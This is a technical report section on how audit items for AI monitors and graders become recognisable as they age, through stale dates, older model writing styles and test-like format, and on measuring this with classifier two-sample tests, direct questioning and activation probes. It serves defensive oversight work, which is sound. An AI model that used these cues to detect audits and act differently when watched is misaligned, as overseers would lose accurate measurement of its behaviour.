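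If both monitors were stricter with anything that looked like a test, Monitor A's audit score would overstate how many forbidden actions it catches in production, and Monitor B's would understate it. Switching monitors would then reverse the direction of the error, even if the audit items stayed the same.

A grader can also misjudge current work without treating it as a test. In June 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor posted a complaint titled *FALSE BUG* about its automatic code reviewer, BugBot. The user's code called a model named "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". BugBot reported the name as a bug on the grounds that "Claude 4" did not exist, although Anthropic had released it the month before. The user guessed that BugBot ran on an older model and didn't receive the current date. An audit set from early 2025 couldn't have revealed this error, because none of its items would have mentioned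 Claude 4.

*RealFactBench* (2025) finds a similar weakness on a larger scale in fact-checking. Models are much worse at checking claims from after their training data ends than claims from before 2024. Part of that decline could come from the newer claims being harder, but BugBot's mistake shows that missing knowledge alone can produce a wrong verdict. An old audit set will therefore tend to be too easy for a grader that has to judge facts.

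### Changing the stated date

Telling a grader the current date only partly stops it from rejecting current dates. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year a model treats as current in two ways. They asked the model directly, and they checked which verb it favored after phrases such as "In 2024 there", where "was" implies that 2024 is over.

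They then put a target year in the system prompt of a small open model that they had trained to use such dates. The model gave the target year when asked in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Across twelve models from three families, the best result for verb tenses was 53.3%. Most of the target years were decades or centuries away, so these figures are weak evidence about a gap of eleven months. But a grader could plausibly give the correct date when asked and still treat recent content as strange.

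The software may also give the model a misleading knowledge cutoff. In the forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reported that GPT-5.4's hidden prompt gave its cutoff as June 2024 and that the model would not reliably state later facts. Another user got it to report news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. A grader with such a prompt might treat a year of events in its training data as unknown.

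A date in the prompt can affect a model's answers even when the task has nothing to do with time. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models on four benchmarks, changing only the date in the system prompt. When one plausible date from 2024 to 2026 was replaced with another, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. The changes largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tried every date in 2024 and found larger swings. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics, and no date was consistently better than the others.

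These results come from models that answered questions. If a grader were equally sensitive to the stated date, 132 of the company's 2,000 audit verdicts (6.6%) would change even though the items and the grader stayed the same. Zahran and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge, but they varied the date given to the models it judged, not the date given to the judge. They also tested monitors that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. On a few dates in mid-December and mid-January, those monitors missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% on the date used to set them up. This is the most direct evidence that a stated date can affect a monitor, though it covers only one small model.

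Zahran and colleagues recommend using one fixed date in the prompt and reporting it with the results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date, and recommend fixing and reporting it only where removal isn't possible. Either approach suits a benchmark, where every item gets the same treatment. For a monitor in daily use, fixing the date only for audit items would be a mistake. If all the audit items were dated January and all the real inputs December, the date alone would be enough to tell them apart. The monitor should receive the same date with audit items as it does with real traffic.

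By default, none of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date, and most don't save the full prompt. An owner who runs audits with such a tool should check what date the grader received.

### Editing the dates in an item

If the stated date has to be current, updating an item to match it can require changing more than the month. Suppose one of the company's items is set on Thursday 15 January 2026. A user writes that the Winter Olympics open in three weeks and that the ticket page still crashes. The agent installs the latest version of a payment library, which the log lists as version 4.2. In December, an engineer replaces "January" with "December" throughout the item.

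The edited item contradicts itself. The new date, 15 December 2026, is a Tuesday. The library has reached version 5.1, so 4.2 is no longer the latest, and the Winter Olympics ended in February. The original item was only old, as a log pasted in by a real user might be, but the edited one describes a day that never happened. A grader that missed the old date might detect the contradiction, as gpt-5-mini did in Andon Labs' simulation.

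The dates are easy to repair. If the engineer moves every date forward by exactly 48 weeks, the item takes place on Thursday 17 December and the weekday is right again. The library version is harder to update. The engineer can change "4.2" to "5.1", but if version 5.1 renamed a function, the agent's code still calls the old name, and the log shows that code running without an error. Correcting the code changes the work that the monitor is supposed to judge.

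Automatic edits can introduce new errors. A script that moves every eight-digit date forward by 48 weeks would turn "claude-sonnet-4-20250514" into "claude-sonnet-4-20260415", a model that never existed. A language model would probably leave such a name alone, but it can introduce errors from its own training data. In *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints*, a developer on Google's forum reports using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to tidy up voice transcripts and finding that it changed "Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Opus 4" to "Opus 3". An owner who used such a model to update old items could make them look even older.

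A new date can also change the correct verdict. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested LLM judges on this effect in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. They wrote answers citing 48 technical standards for the internet that newer standards had replaced. Each answer was correct if the question asked about a date before the replacement and wrong if it asked about a later date. The four judges in the main test, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, accepted nearly all the answers that were correct for their date. In an earlier pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date.

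If an owner changed the date of one of these correct answers to after the cited source was replaced but kept the old label, a careful grader would reject the answer and be marked wrong, as would a grader that rejects every old citation.

Deleting dates avoids contradictions, but if most real transcripts contain timestamps, a grader or monitor can still recognize the audit items because they have none. Deleting dates can also make an item impossible to judge, since nobody can tell whether a citation was current without knowing when someone made it.

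Editing an item is safest when the timestamp in its metadata is the only sign of its date. For example, a request to sort a list of names could come from any month, so a new timestamp wouldn't contradict anything in it.

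## Responses written by outdated models

A request from January can still look ordinary in December, but the response stored with it came from the model the company used at the time, and the company may have replaced that model since.

Suppose the company in the running example moves its coding agents to a new model on 1 July, which can take one edit to a settings file. Its engineers ask for the same kinds of work as before, so the requests (x in the formula for a grading call) hardly change. But the new model now writes every response (y), while all 2,000 audit items still contain the old model's words and commands.

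How old the audit items then look depends on how differently the two models write, and on whether the monitor can detect the difference.

### Telling models apart by their writing

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each. The classifier identified the correct model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

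Similar classifiers for four small open models also worked on unfamiliar requests. One trained on UltraChat, a collection of mostly synthetic dialogues, correctly classified 92.4% of responses to real users' prompts from WildChat. Telling the models to write at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and telling them to use plain text lowered it to 91.4%.

Rewriting didn't remove the differences either. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another language model rephrased or translated the responses, and was well above chance even for summaries. Paraphrasing old audit responses with a current model would therefore probably leave traces of the old model in them. Generating new responses, which a later section covers, is more thorough.

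### Features that can date a response

Much of a model's style lies in which words it uses. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that accuracy in identifying which of the five chat models wrote a response was still 88.9% after Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each response into random order. Openings are especially distinctive because many models have a usual one, such as "Certainly!" The first token alone (a word or part of a word) was enough for about 50% accuracy.

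Response length also varies by model, even under the same limit. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families for texts of 90 to 220 words. The Claude models averaged 199 words and the Mistral models averaged 162. But length is weak evidence of which model wrote any one item, because every model writes some short responses and some long ones.

Layout is more distinctive. A classifier given only the formatting marks from the five chat models' responses, such as those for headings and lists, identified the right model 73.1% of the time. Punctuation also varies between models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had recent models explain how they recognised other models' writing. In their explanations, they associated GPT models with curly quotation marks, Claude with spaces around dashes, and Gemini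 with a mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

Storage can alter a text's typography. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that publishing and indexing had turned curly quotation marks and dashes in human-written scientific abstracts into plain characters, while model-written abstracts still had them, so both groups had to be converted to the same plain forms before they were compared. An audit set that has passed through a spreadsheet or database could lose its typography in the same way, and would then differ from live traffic for a reason unrelated to the model's age.

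Refusals and errors can also change between versions. If the old model declined risky requests with a stock apology and the new one explains what it can do instead, the apology would become rare in real traffic. An error can mark a response as outdated if later models stop making it. One possible example is GPT-5.1's use of web search as a calculator, which Sheahan and Carroll measured.

For agents, visible reasoning and the syntax of tool calls may matter more than any of these features, but published evidence on them as signs that a transcript is old is hard to find. If January's model returned its full reasoning and July's model returns only a summary, every January transcript would contain a kind of text that no longer occurs in production. If the old model called tools one at a time and the new one sends several calls together, the structure of a transcript would show which model produced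 it.

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code doesn't receive the agent's messages, so it could recognise an old model only by its tool calls. According to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, researchers have identified who wrote source code by its style. But the experiments described here used ordinary prose, so their accuracy figures may not apply to tool calls.

### From family to version

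Recognising which family of models wrote a response doesn't usually show how old the response is, because a text recognisably by Claude might come from a model released last week. The family shows an item's age only if the company has switched developers, for instance from GPT models to Claude, so that the old family no longer appears in its traffic. Otherwise, a grader would have to distinguish between versions within the same family.

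Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Successive versions of a model may differ more than these four, which came from one series. The same team was 96.8% accurate at distinguishing a Qwen2.5 model from its base version, which had not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Developers often change that training between releases.

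Ko and colleagues measured how much new model versions differ from old ones. They trained classifiers on about 30,000 texts from one version in each of five families and tested them on three later versions. The GPT classifier, for example, was trained on texts from GPT-5 and tested on whether it recognised texts from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra as GPT writing. Sun and colleagues' method identified the right family for 99.6% of texts from the original versions but only 72.0% from the later ones. A new method, which compares how probable each word is under a model of each family's writing, reached 84.3% on the later versions.

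Later versions of a model write differently enough that their texts often look like those of another model family. This is indirect evidence of ageing, because the classifiers had to ignore differences between versions, whereas a grader looking for old items would benefit from those differences.

Nakajima and Mizuno found that language models' word use changes mostly at a few releases. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal. They then trained detectors to separate the rewrites from human-written abstracts, and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human abstracts. For 18 of the 20 later versions, detectors trained only on rewrites by the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85.5% of the rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5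 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

To compare two versions' vocabularies, Nakajima and Mizuno used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P and Q be the shares of each word in the two versions' rewrites, and let R be their average:

R = ½P + ½Q

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which MAUVE also uses. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if both versions use each word at the same rate and 1 if they have no words in common. Across 253 pairs of versions, detection rates tended to be lower when the divergence was larger (a rank correlation of −0.85), and this remained true after adjusting for the time between releases. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

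This makes the number of releases since January a poor measure of how old an audit response looks. A detector trained only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, but one trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of those by any version from GPT-5 onward. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models likewise caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 each seem to lack the features that mark the other's writing. An owner may therefore need to refresh an audit set after one release but not after the next.

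These detectors distinguished model-written text from human text, not one model version from another. A classifier trained to tell January's responses from December's would be a more direct test, and might do better than the results above suggest. LLMmap, a tool described in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, identifies 42 versions with over 95% accuracy, but it needs the unknown model's answers to eight specially written queries, which a grader can't get from a finished transcript.

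### What a grader could recognise unaided

A grader normally has only the item in front of it and what it learned in training, whereas a trained classifier has thousands of labelled examples. Desai and colleagues tested five recent models under the grader's conditions. They collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, and asked the five to name the developer, family and version of the model that wrote each text. They gave the five no examples, no list of candidates and no internet access.

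On texts from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the developer correctly 99.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so about 98% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right for 58.8% of these texts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 28.7%. On texts from the other eight developers, even Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time.

The detectors did far worse at identifying exact model versions. For the three writing models released before mid-2025, Opus 5.5 named the exact model about half the time and Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of texts. For the 24 models released in 2026, Opus 5.5 was never right, and Fable 5.2 was right on one of 1,792 texts. The detectors usually named an older model from the same developer instead.

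January's and December's responses might therefore both look to the company's monitor as if they came from older models, which wouldn't help it tell them apart. But this protection may be temporary, because the longer a model has been public, the more of its writing newer models will probably have been trained on. A monitor released in 2028 might identify a model from January 2026 as easily as Fable 5.2 identifies one from 2024. The audit items would then become easier to recognise because the monitor had changed. This trend is plausible but not established, since the test included only three older models.

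If the monitor and the agents run on the same new model, that model wrote the current responses but not January's. A monitor that could recognise its own writing could then distinguish old responses from current ones, even when the version isn't named.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three studies of such self-recognition, which had mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could distinguish their own output from that of people and other models to some extent, and became very good at it after further training. Laine and colleagues found that only some models did clearly better than chance. Davidson and colleagues found that models could not consistently recognise their own output, because they chose the answer they considered best.

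*Know Thyself?* (2025) reported weaker results. When models were asked which of ten models had written a text, their accuracy was close to chance. When they were asked only whether they had written it themselves, most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering "no" if it had written one text in ten. Most did answer "no" nearly every time. Newer models are clearly better at recognising developers, but the test by Desai and colleagues gives little sign that they are especially good at recognising texts from their own model family. Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 95.7% of Claude texts, slightly less often than for texts from OpenAI or Google.

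A model may also hold information about authorship that its answers don't reveal. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that could recognise its own text. They found a pattern in its activations that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used a classifier on models' activations to separate the models' own news summaries from human-written ones, and found a strong signal even in very short texts. Distinguishing a model's summary from a person's is probably much easier than distinguishing it from a summary by last year's version of the same model.

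In the tests that relied on models' answers, the models also had to say who wrote the text, which a monitor checking for forbidden actions is not instructed to do.

### New behaviour under an old name

An owner may not know that the model has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave an early example of such a change by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The June version also answered fewer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that when the same version was asked again, its answers changed in only 2.8% or 7.0% of cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall of 33 percentage points.

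*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month and found that its results changed in steps. ChatGPT's score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Results were then stable until they changed again between June and July. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had replaced the model twice, though *ChatLog* could only infer the updates from the scores.

The problem still appeared in a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also reports. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The developer can point such a name at an updated model without notifying the software that uses it.

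If the metadata of an audit item and a real input both give only the model's general name, the owner cannot tell from it whether the same version wrote both responses. Many developers also offer names that refer to one fixed version. An owner who uses these and records them with every audit item can at least tell which version wrote each response. Where only a general name is available, a sudden change in the length, vocabulary or layout of responses may be the first sign of an update.

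### A retired model can stay in service

A model can leave production traffic gradually, as GPT-4o did. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI first withdrew it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. On 29 January 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it did so.

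Suppose a grader scores ChatGPT conversations, and its audit items contain GPT-4o responses from early 2025. Even before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so few people used it that nearly all the traffic already differed from those items. An owner who waited for the official retirement to update the items would have acted too late.

The same date matters little for a product that uses OpenAI's API, because GPT-4o remained available there. Nakajima and Mizuno could still reach all 23 of their versions on 13 September 2026, including a GPT-4o version from November 2024. Organisations can also restore selected older models in ChatGPT for a limited transition period, using a setting described in OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. The owner therefore has to count how many responses in its own traffic come from each model.

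Audit items with responses from an old model are harder to identify if even a small share of real traffic still comes from that model. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an audit item with a GPT-4o response, and 0.1% of the real responses also come from GPT-4o. If a grader recognised GPT-4o perfectly and treated every GPT-4o response as an audit item, it would be right about half the time. Once all real users had moved to other models, it would be right every time.

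However, a grader never recognizes a model's responses perfectly. If it misjudged 5% of responses in each direction, then even with no real GPT-4o traffic left, a response that it took for GPT-4o's would have only about a 2% chance of being an audit item, because the grader would also mistake about 50 of the 999 real inputs for GPT-4o's. An old model's style would then help the grader mainly when combined with other tells, such as an old date.

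### Old style in new traffic

Current traffic also contains text written by old models. A user may paste in a report that GPT-4o wrote in 2025 and ask for a shorter version, or an agent may open a file full of code by a model that its company no longer uses. The old writing is then only in the request or the tool records, whereas in an old audit item it is also in the response. A grader could use that difference to tell old audit items from current traffic, though this would be harder if it received everything as a single block of text.

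New models can pick up an older model's style by training on its output. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 to its Chinese developer, Moonshot, but none of the texts by the later Kimi K3. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed nearly all of K3's texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with Anthropic's reports that Moonshot had trained on Claude's output. If a company replaced Claude with such a model, the old and new responses might look more alike than one would expect from models by different developers.

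Instructions can change style while the model stays the same. If the company tells its agents in July to answer in plain text, headings and bullet points largely disappear from its traffic, and January's formatted responses stand out. A new version seems to affect wording more than a new instruction does. Ko and colleagues also tested their classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of text that the same model versions had written in the role of, for example, a patent specialist. The method of Sun and colleagues was still right 95.0% of the time, compared with 72.0% on new versions with the original instructions.

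That comparison probably understates how much effect instructions can have, because the role-playing prompt set the same length limit as the original one and ruled out lists and headings. A company's instructions may run to several pages and prescribe tone, structure and the wording of refusals. An owner who saves those instructions and the model's version with each audit item can check later which of the two has changed.

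## Measuring whether an audit set looks old

Old dates, obsolete commands and an old model's style can each make an audit item stand out. To measure their combined effect, an owner can train a classifier to tell audit items from current production inputs. If it does much better than guessing on items left out of its training, the audit set differs from the traffic. MAUVE gives one figure for a whole collection, but a classifier also scores each item, so an engineer can read the audit items that were easiest to tell from traffic.

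### The classifier two-sample test

Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the basic procedure, which needs one extra rule about users and conversations:

1. Sample equal numbers of audit items and current production items, and label each one with its source.
2. Split them at random into a training part and a held-out part, with no user or conversation in both.
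3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source.
4. Run it on the held-out part and measure how well it does.

The samples should differ only in what the owner wants to measure. Suppose half of the company's 2,000 audit items show harmless work and half show forbidden actions. Nearly all of December's real inputs are harmless, so a classifier trained to tell the full audit set from those inputs could do well just by recognising forbidden actions. The engineer should therefore compare the 1,000 harmless audit items with 1,000 harmless real inputs. The forbidden items need a separate test against real forbidden actions, and the company may have caught only a few dozen of those. In both tests, the classifier should receive exactly the same input as the monitor.

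Keeping all inputs from the same user or conversation in one part prevents false alarms. If one employee wrote 40 of the December inputs and they ended up in both parts, the classifier could learn to recognise that employee's project and appear better than it is. Audit items made from the same template should stay together for the same reason. The engineer can check the split by running the test on two random groups of December users. The classifier should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the same users or conversations have probably ended up in both parts.

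Accuracy is the share of held-out items that the classifier assigns to the right source. AUC (the AUROC of earlier sections) is the chance that it ranks a random audit item as more audit-like than a random production item. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that tests based on accuracy can miss real differences because they only count right and wrong answers. AUC uses the whole ranking. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) also uses the whole ranking, through a rank-sum statistic that contains the same information as AUC.

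Both measures need an interval. If the two sources don't differ, accuracy on n held-out items is roughly normally distributed around 1/2, with a variance of 1/(4n). With 500 audit items and 500 production items held out, guessing would give an accuracy between 46.9% and 53.1% in 95% of tests. For results above chance, *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) uses Wilson's interval, a standard formula for proportions. For an accuracy of 80% on those 1,000 items, the interval would be 77.4% to 82.4%. These formulas assume the items are independent. If a few users wrote most of them, the engineer should resample whole users instead, which usually gives a wider interval.

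### The best that any classifier could do

How well a classifier can do depends on how much the two sources overlap. With equal numbers of audit and production items, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + TV) / 2

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible difference between the share of audit items that fit a rule, such as "contains a date before June", and the share of production items that fit it. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no item could come from both. If the best rule fits 80% of audit items and 20% of production items, TV is 0.60, and a classifier that uses the rule is right 80% of the time.

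Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives this limit for detectors of AI-written text and points out that no algorithm can get around it, because when an item could have come from either source, the text doesn't show which one produced it.

Nobody can calculate TV for real transcripts directly, but any classifier gives a minimum. An accuracy of 80% means that TV is at least 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. AUC also has a ceiling, which *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives as

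AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.60, no classifier could have an AUC above 0.92.

A classifier's result is only a minimum estimate of how easily the audit set can be distinguished from the traffic, so the test can show that the two differ but can't show that they don't. A small classifier with a thousand training examples might miss that a product in an audit item no longer exists, while a monitor built on a large language model might detect it. An engineer who gets a result near 0.5 should try other kinds of classifier before trusting the result.

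Even the 80% accurate rule above would be of little use to a monitor in daily work. If one in every 1,000 inputs is an audit item, an input that fits the rule has only about a 0.4% chance of being an audit item.

Audit items are riskier to send in batches than one at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that two sources become easier to separate when a detector sees several samples from the same one together. A classifier that is 80% accurate on single items would be about 97% accurate on batches of five from the same source, assuming that the items are independent and the scores for each source follow bell curves of equal width. An owner who sends several items to a grader in one call should therefore mix audit items with real ones.

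### Separating age from construction

A high AUC can come from the construction gap as well as from age. The engineer can separate the two by running the test on each pair of three samples: the audit items (A), the production traffic from when the company made those items (P₀), and the current traffic (Pₜ). Each test uses the same kind of classifier and 500 held-out items from each source. The values below are invented.

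| Samples compared | What could differ | Accuracy | Minimum TV | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January audit items and January traffic (A, P₀) | Construction | 64% | 0.28 | 0.69 (0.66–0.72) |
| January traffic and December traffic (P₀, Pₜ) | Age | 72% | 0.44 | 0.80 (0.77–0.83) |
| January audit items and December traffic (A, Pₜ) | Both | 80% | 0.60 | 0.88 (0.86–0.90) |

In this example, the traffic has changed more since January than the audit items originally differed from it. Newer items would help, but if the engineers wrote them the same way as the old ones, a classifier could probably still separate them from the traffic with an AUC of about 0.69.

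The three distances are related by an inequality:

TV(A, Pₜ) ≤ TV(A, P₀) + TV(P₀, Pₜ)

Here, 0.60 is less than 0.28 + 0.44 = 0.72. The inequality gives only a bound, because the two gaps can overlap or cancel out, so the 0.60 can't be split into 0.28 from construction and 0.32 from age. For example, if the engineers wrote longer and more detailed requests in January than real users did, and real users were writing that way too by December, the audit items would fit December's traffic better than January's. With gaps of 0.28 and 0.44, the distance between the audit items and December's traffic could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.72.

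The table's TV values are also only lower bounds, so they could violate the inequality by accident. If they violated it by more than chance would explain, at least one classifier must have missed real differences.

Two of the three comparisons need real traffic from January. A company that kept none can measure only the combined gap, and it won't know whether to write its items differently or just more often. So it is worth saving a sample of traffic with each new audit set, if privacy rules allow it.

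### Finding which tells matter

To find out what the classifier relies on, the engineer can remove one tell at a time, retrain the classifier and see how far the AUC falls. Here are some invented results for the January audit items and December traffic:

| Change | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Dates and version numbers masked | 0.87 |
| Responses regenerated | 0.80 |
| Task mix matched | 0.86 |
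| All three | 0.71 |

The engineer has to treat both samples alike when making each change. If the engineer replaces dates with a placeholder only in the audit items, the classifier can use the placeholder to identify those items with certainty. If a current model writes new responses only for the audit items, the classifier may pick up differences between the test software and the live product, so the engineer should regenerate the responses in both samples with the same software. To match the task mix, the engineer can weight the items as described earlier, or choose production inputs with the same share of each task as the audit set.

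In this example, the separate changes lower the AUC by 0.01, 0.08 and 0.02, a total of 0.11, but together they lower it by 0.17. The tells overlap, so removing the dates barely lowers the AUC while the old responses are still there. An engineer who tested only the dates might wrongly conclude that they don't matter. It also helps to remove all three tells and then put back one at a time. The final AUC of 0.71 is close to the 0.69 for January's items against January's traffic, which suggests that most of what remains is the construction gap.

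Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on coding conversations with six models, asking judge models whether each conversation was an evaluation or real use. In one version, the judges saw the user's first message and the original response. In the other, each judge first wrote its own response to the same message. The average score for "evaluation" differed by 0.147 between the most and least test-like sources with the original responses, but by only 0.096 with the judges' own. The Claude Opus 4.5 conversations looked the most real of the six with Claude's responses, but the most like tests with the judges' responses.

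The style of the responses therefore mattered more than the users' requests. In a related test, Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of each conversation, but the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the judges' scores. Regenerating only the final response may therefore leave traces of the old model.

A monitor has no labelled examples to learn from, so it may rely on different cues from a trained classifier. For example, an obsolete date might affect a monitor with access to today's date much more than it affects the classifier. The engineer has to test the monitor itself to find out which cues it uses.

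### Asking a model directly

The simplest way to measure this is to show a model an item and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) built the first large benchmark for this, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. According to Li and colleagues, the best of nine frontier models reached an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. If graders behave the same way, items for a monitor of coding agents may be harder to disguise than chats.

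The wording of the question affects the result. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 questions and picked up to five for each model. Some didn't mention evaluation, such as one about whether the person asking seemed to already know what a good answer would look like. Choosing questions for each model raised the AUC by up to 0.08 compared with the fixed set.

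Asking a model whether an item is a test can also make the item seem more test-like to it. If this effect is equal for every item, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. But the question may affect ambiguous real chats more than obvious tests, and a model might not answer honestly. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Models also weigh the same clue differently. One transcript contained a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too.

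To use this method on an audit set, an owner should question the monitor in a separate call, so that the question can't influence its verdict. The question must be about whether the monitor is being tested, as in "Did someone send this transcript to check your judgment?", not whether the agent in the transcript was. The owner should also ask it about current production inputs. If the monitor labels 30% of the audit items as checks, but also 30% of real inputs, its answers don't distinguish between the two.

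A direct comparison doesn't need that baseline. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of endings to the same coding session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. With the simplest simulation, it chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs. After the team improved the simulation, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An owner could likewise show a model one January item and one December input for the same kind of task and ask which is older.

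### What makes a transcript look like a test

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also published a much larger test of direct questioning in 2026. They had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own work and classify each one as real traffic or an evaluation. It classified as evaluations 5.38% of about 300,000 production conversations and 5.12% of about 224,000 simulated deployments, in which it had written a new reply to a real conversation. For traditional evaluations, from mathematics problems to tests for scheming, the rate was between 98.9% and 100%.

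GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for evaluations had similar features because users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the rule that, for any detector, the difference between two such rates can't exceed TV. Even the least recognisable group of evaluations was therefore at a distance of at least 0.93 from production traffic. The minimum for the simulated deployments is only 0.003, but they could still be separable from real traffic. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a conversation looked like an evaluation, and a classifier trained to detect whether a model had rewritten the last reply might do much better.

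Smaller models seem to rely on format even more. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format of the task or artificial-looking details such as made-up names. In the largest models, with about 12 billion parameters or more, around 60% of the reasons were of this kind, and about 35% involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the request. The reasons were sorted into categories introduced by Needham and colleagues. None of the four categories the paper describes is about age, although an outdated date could perhaps count as an artificial detail.

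They also used an automatic editor to replace wording that had pushed the models towards "evaluation", in effect a masking test on the models' own verdicts. On average, 48.2% of the verdicts changed to real use. Format can therefore cause such verdicts and isn't just something models mention afterwards to justify them.

### Probes of a model's internal states

A model might recognise a test even if its answers don't show it. Researchers check for this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its answers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that probes could separate real evaluation and deployment prompts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used such probes to judge how authentic evaluation prompts looked, and found that existing tests for deception looked like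 tests. The owner of a monitor built on an open model could run the same check on audit items.

Such a probe may have learned only to recognise format. Researchers usually train probes on benchmark questions and casual chats, which differ in purpose and format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separated purpose from format by also rewriting real users' requests in a strict benchmark format and using casual conversation as a stand-in for evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) summarises research by Devbunova which found that ordinary probes mainly track format. Probes trained on pairs that break the link between format and purpose picked up a real signal of purpose.

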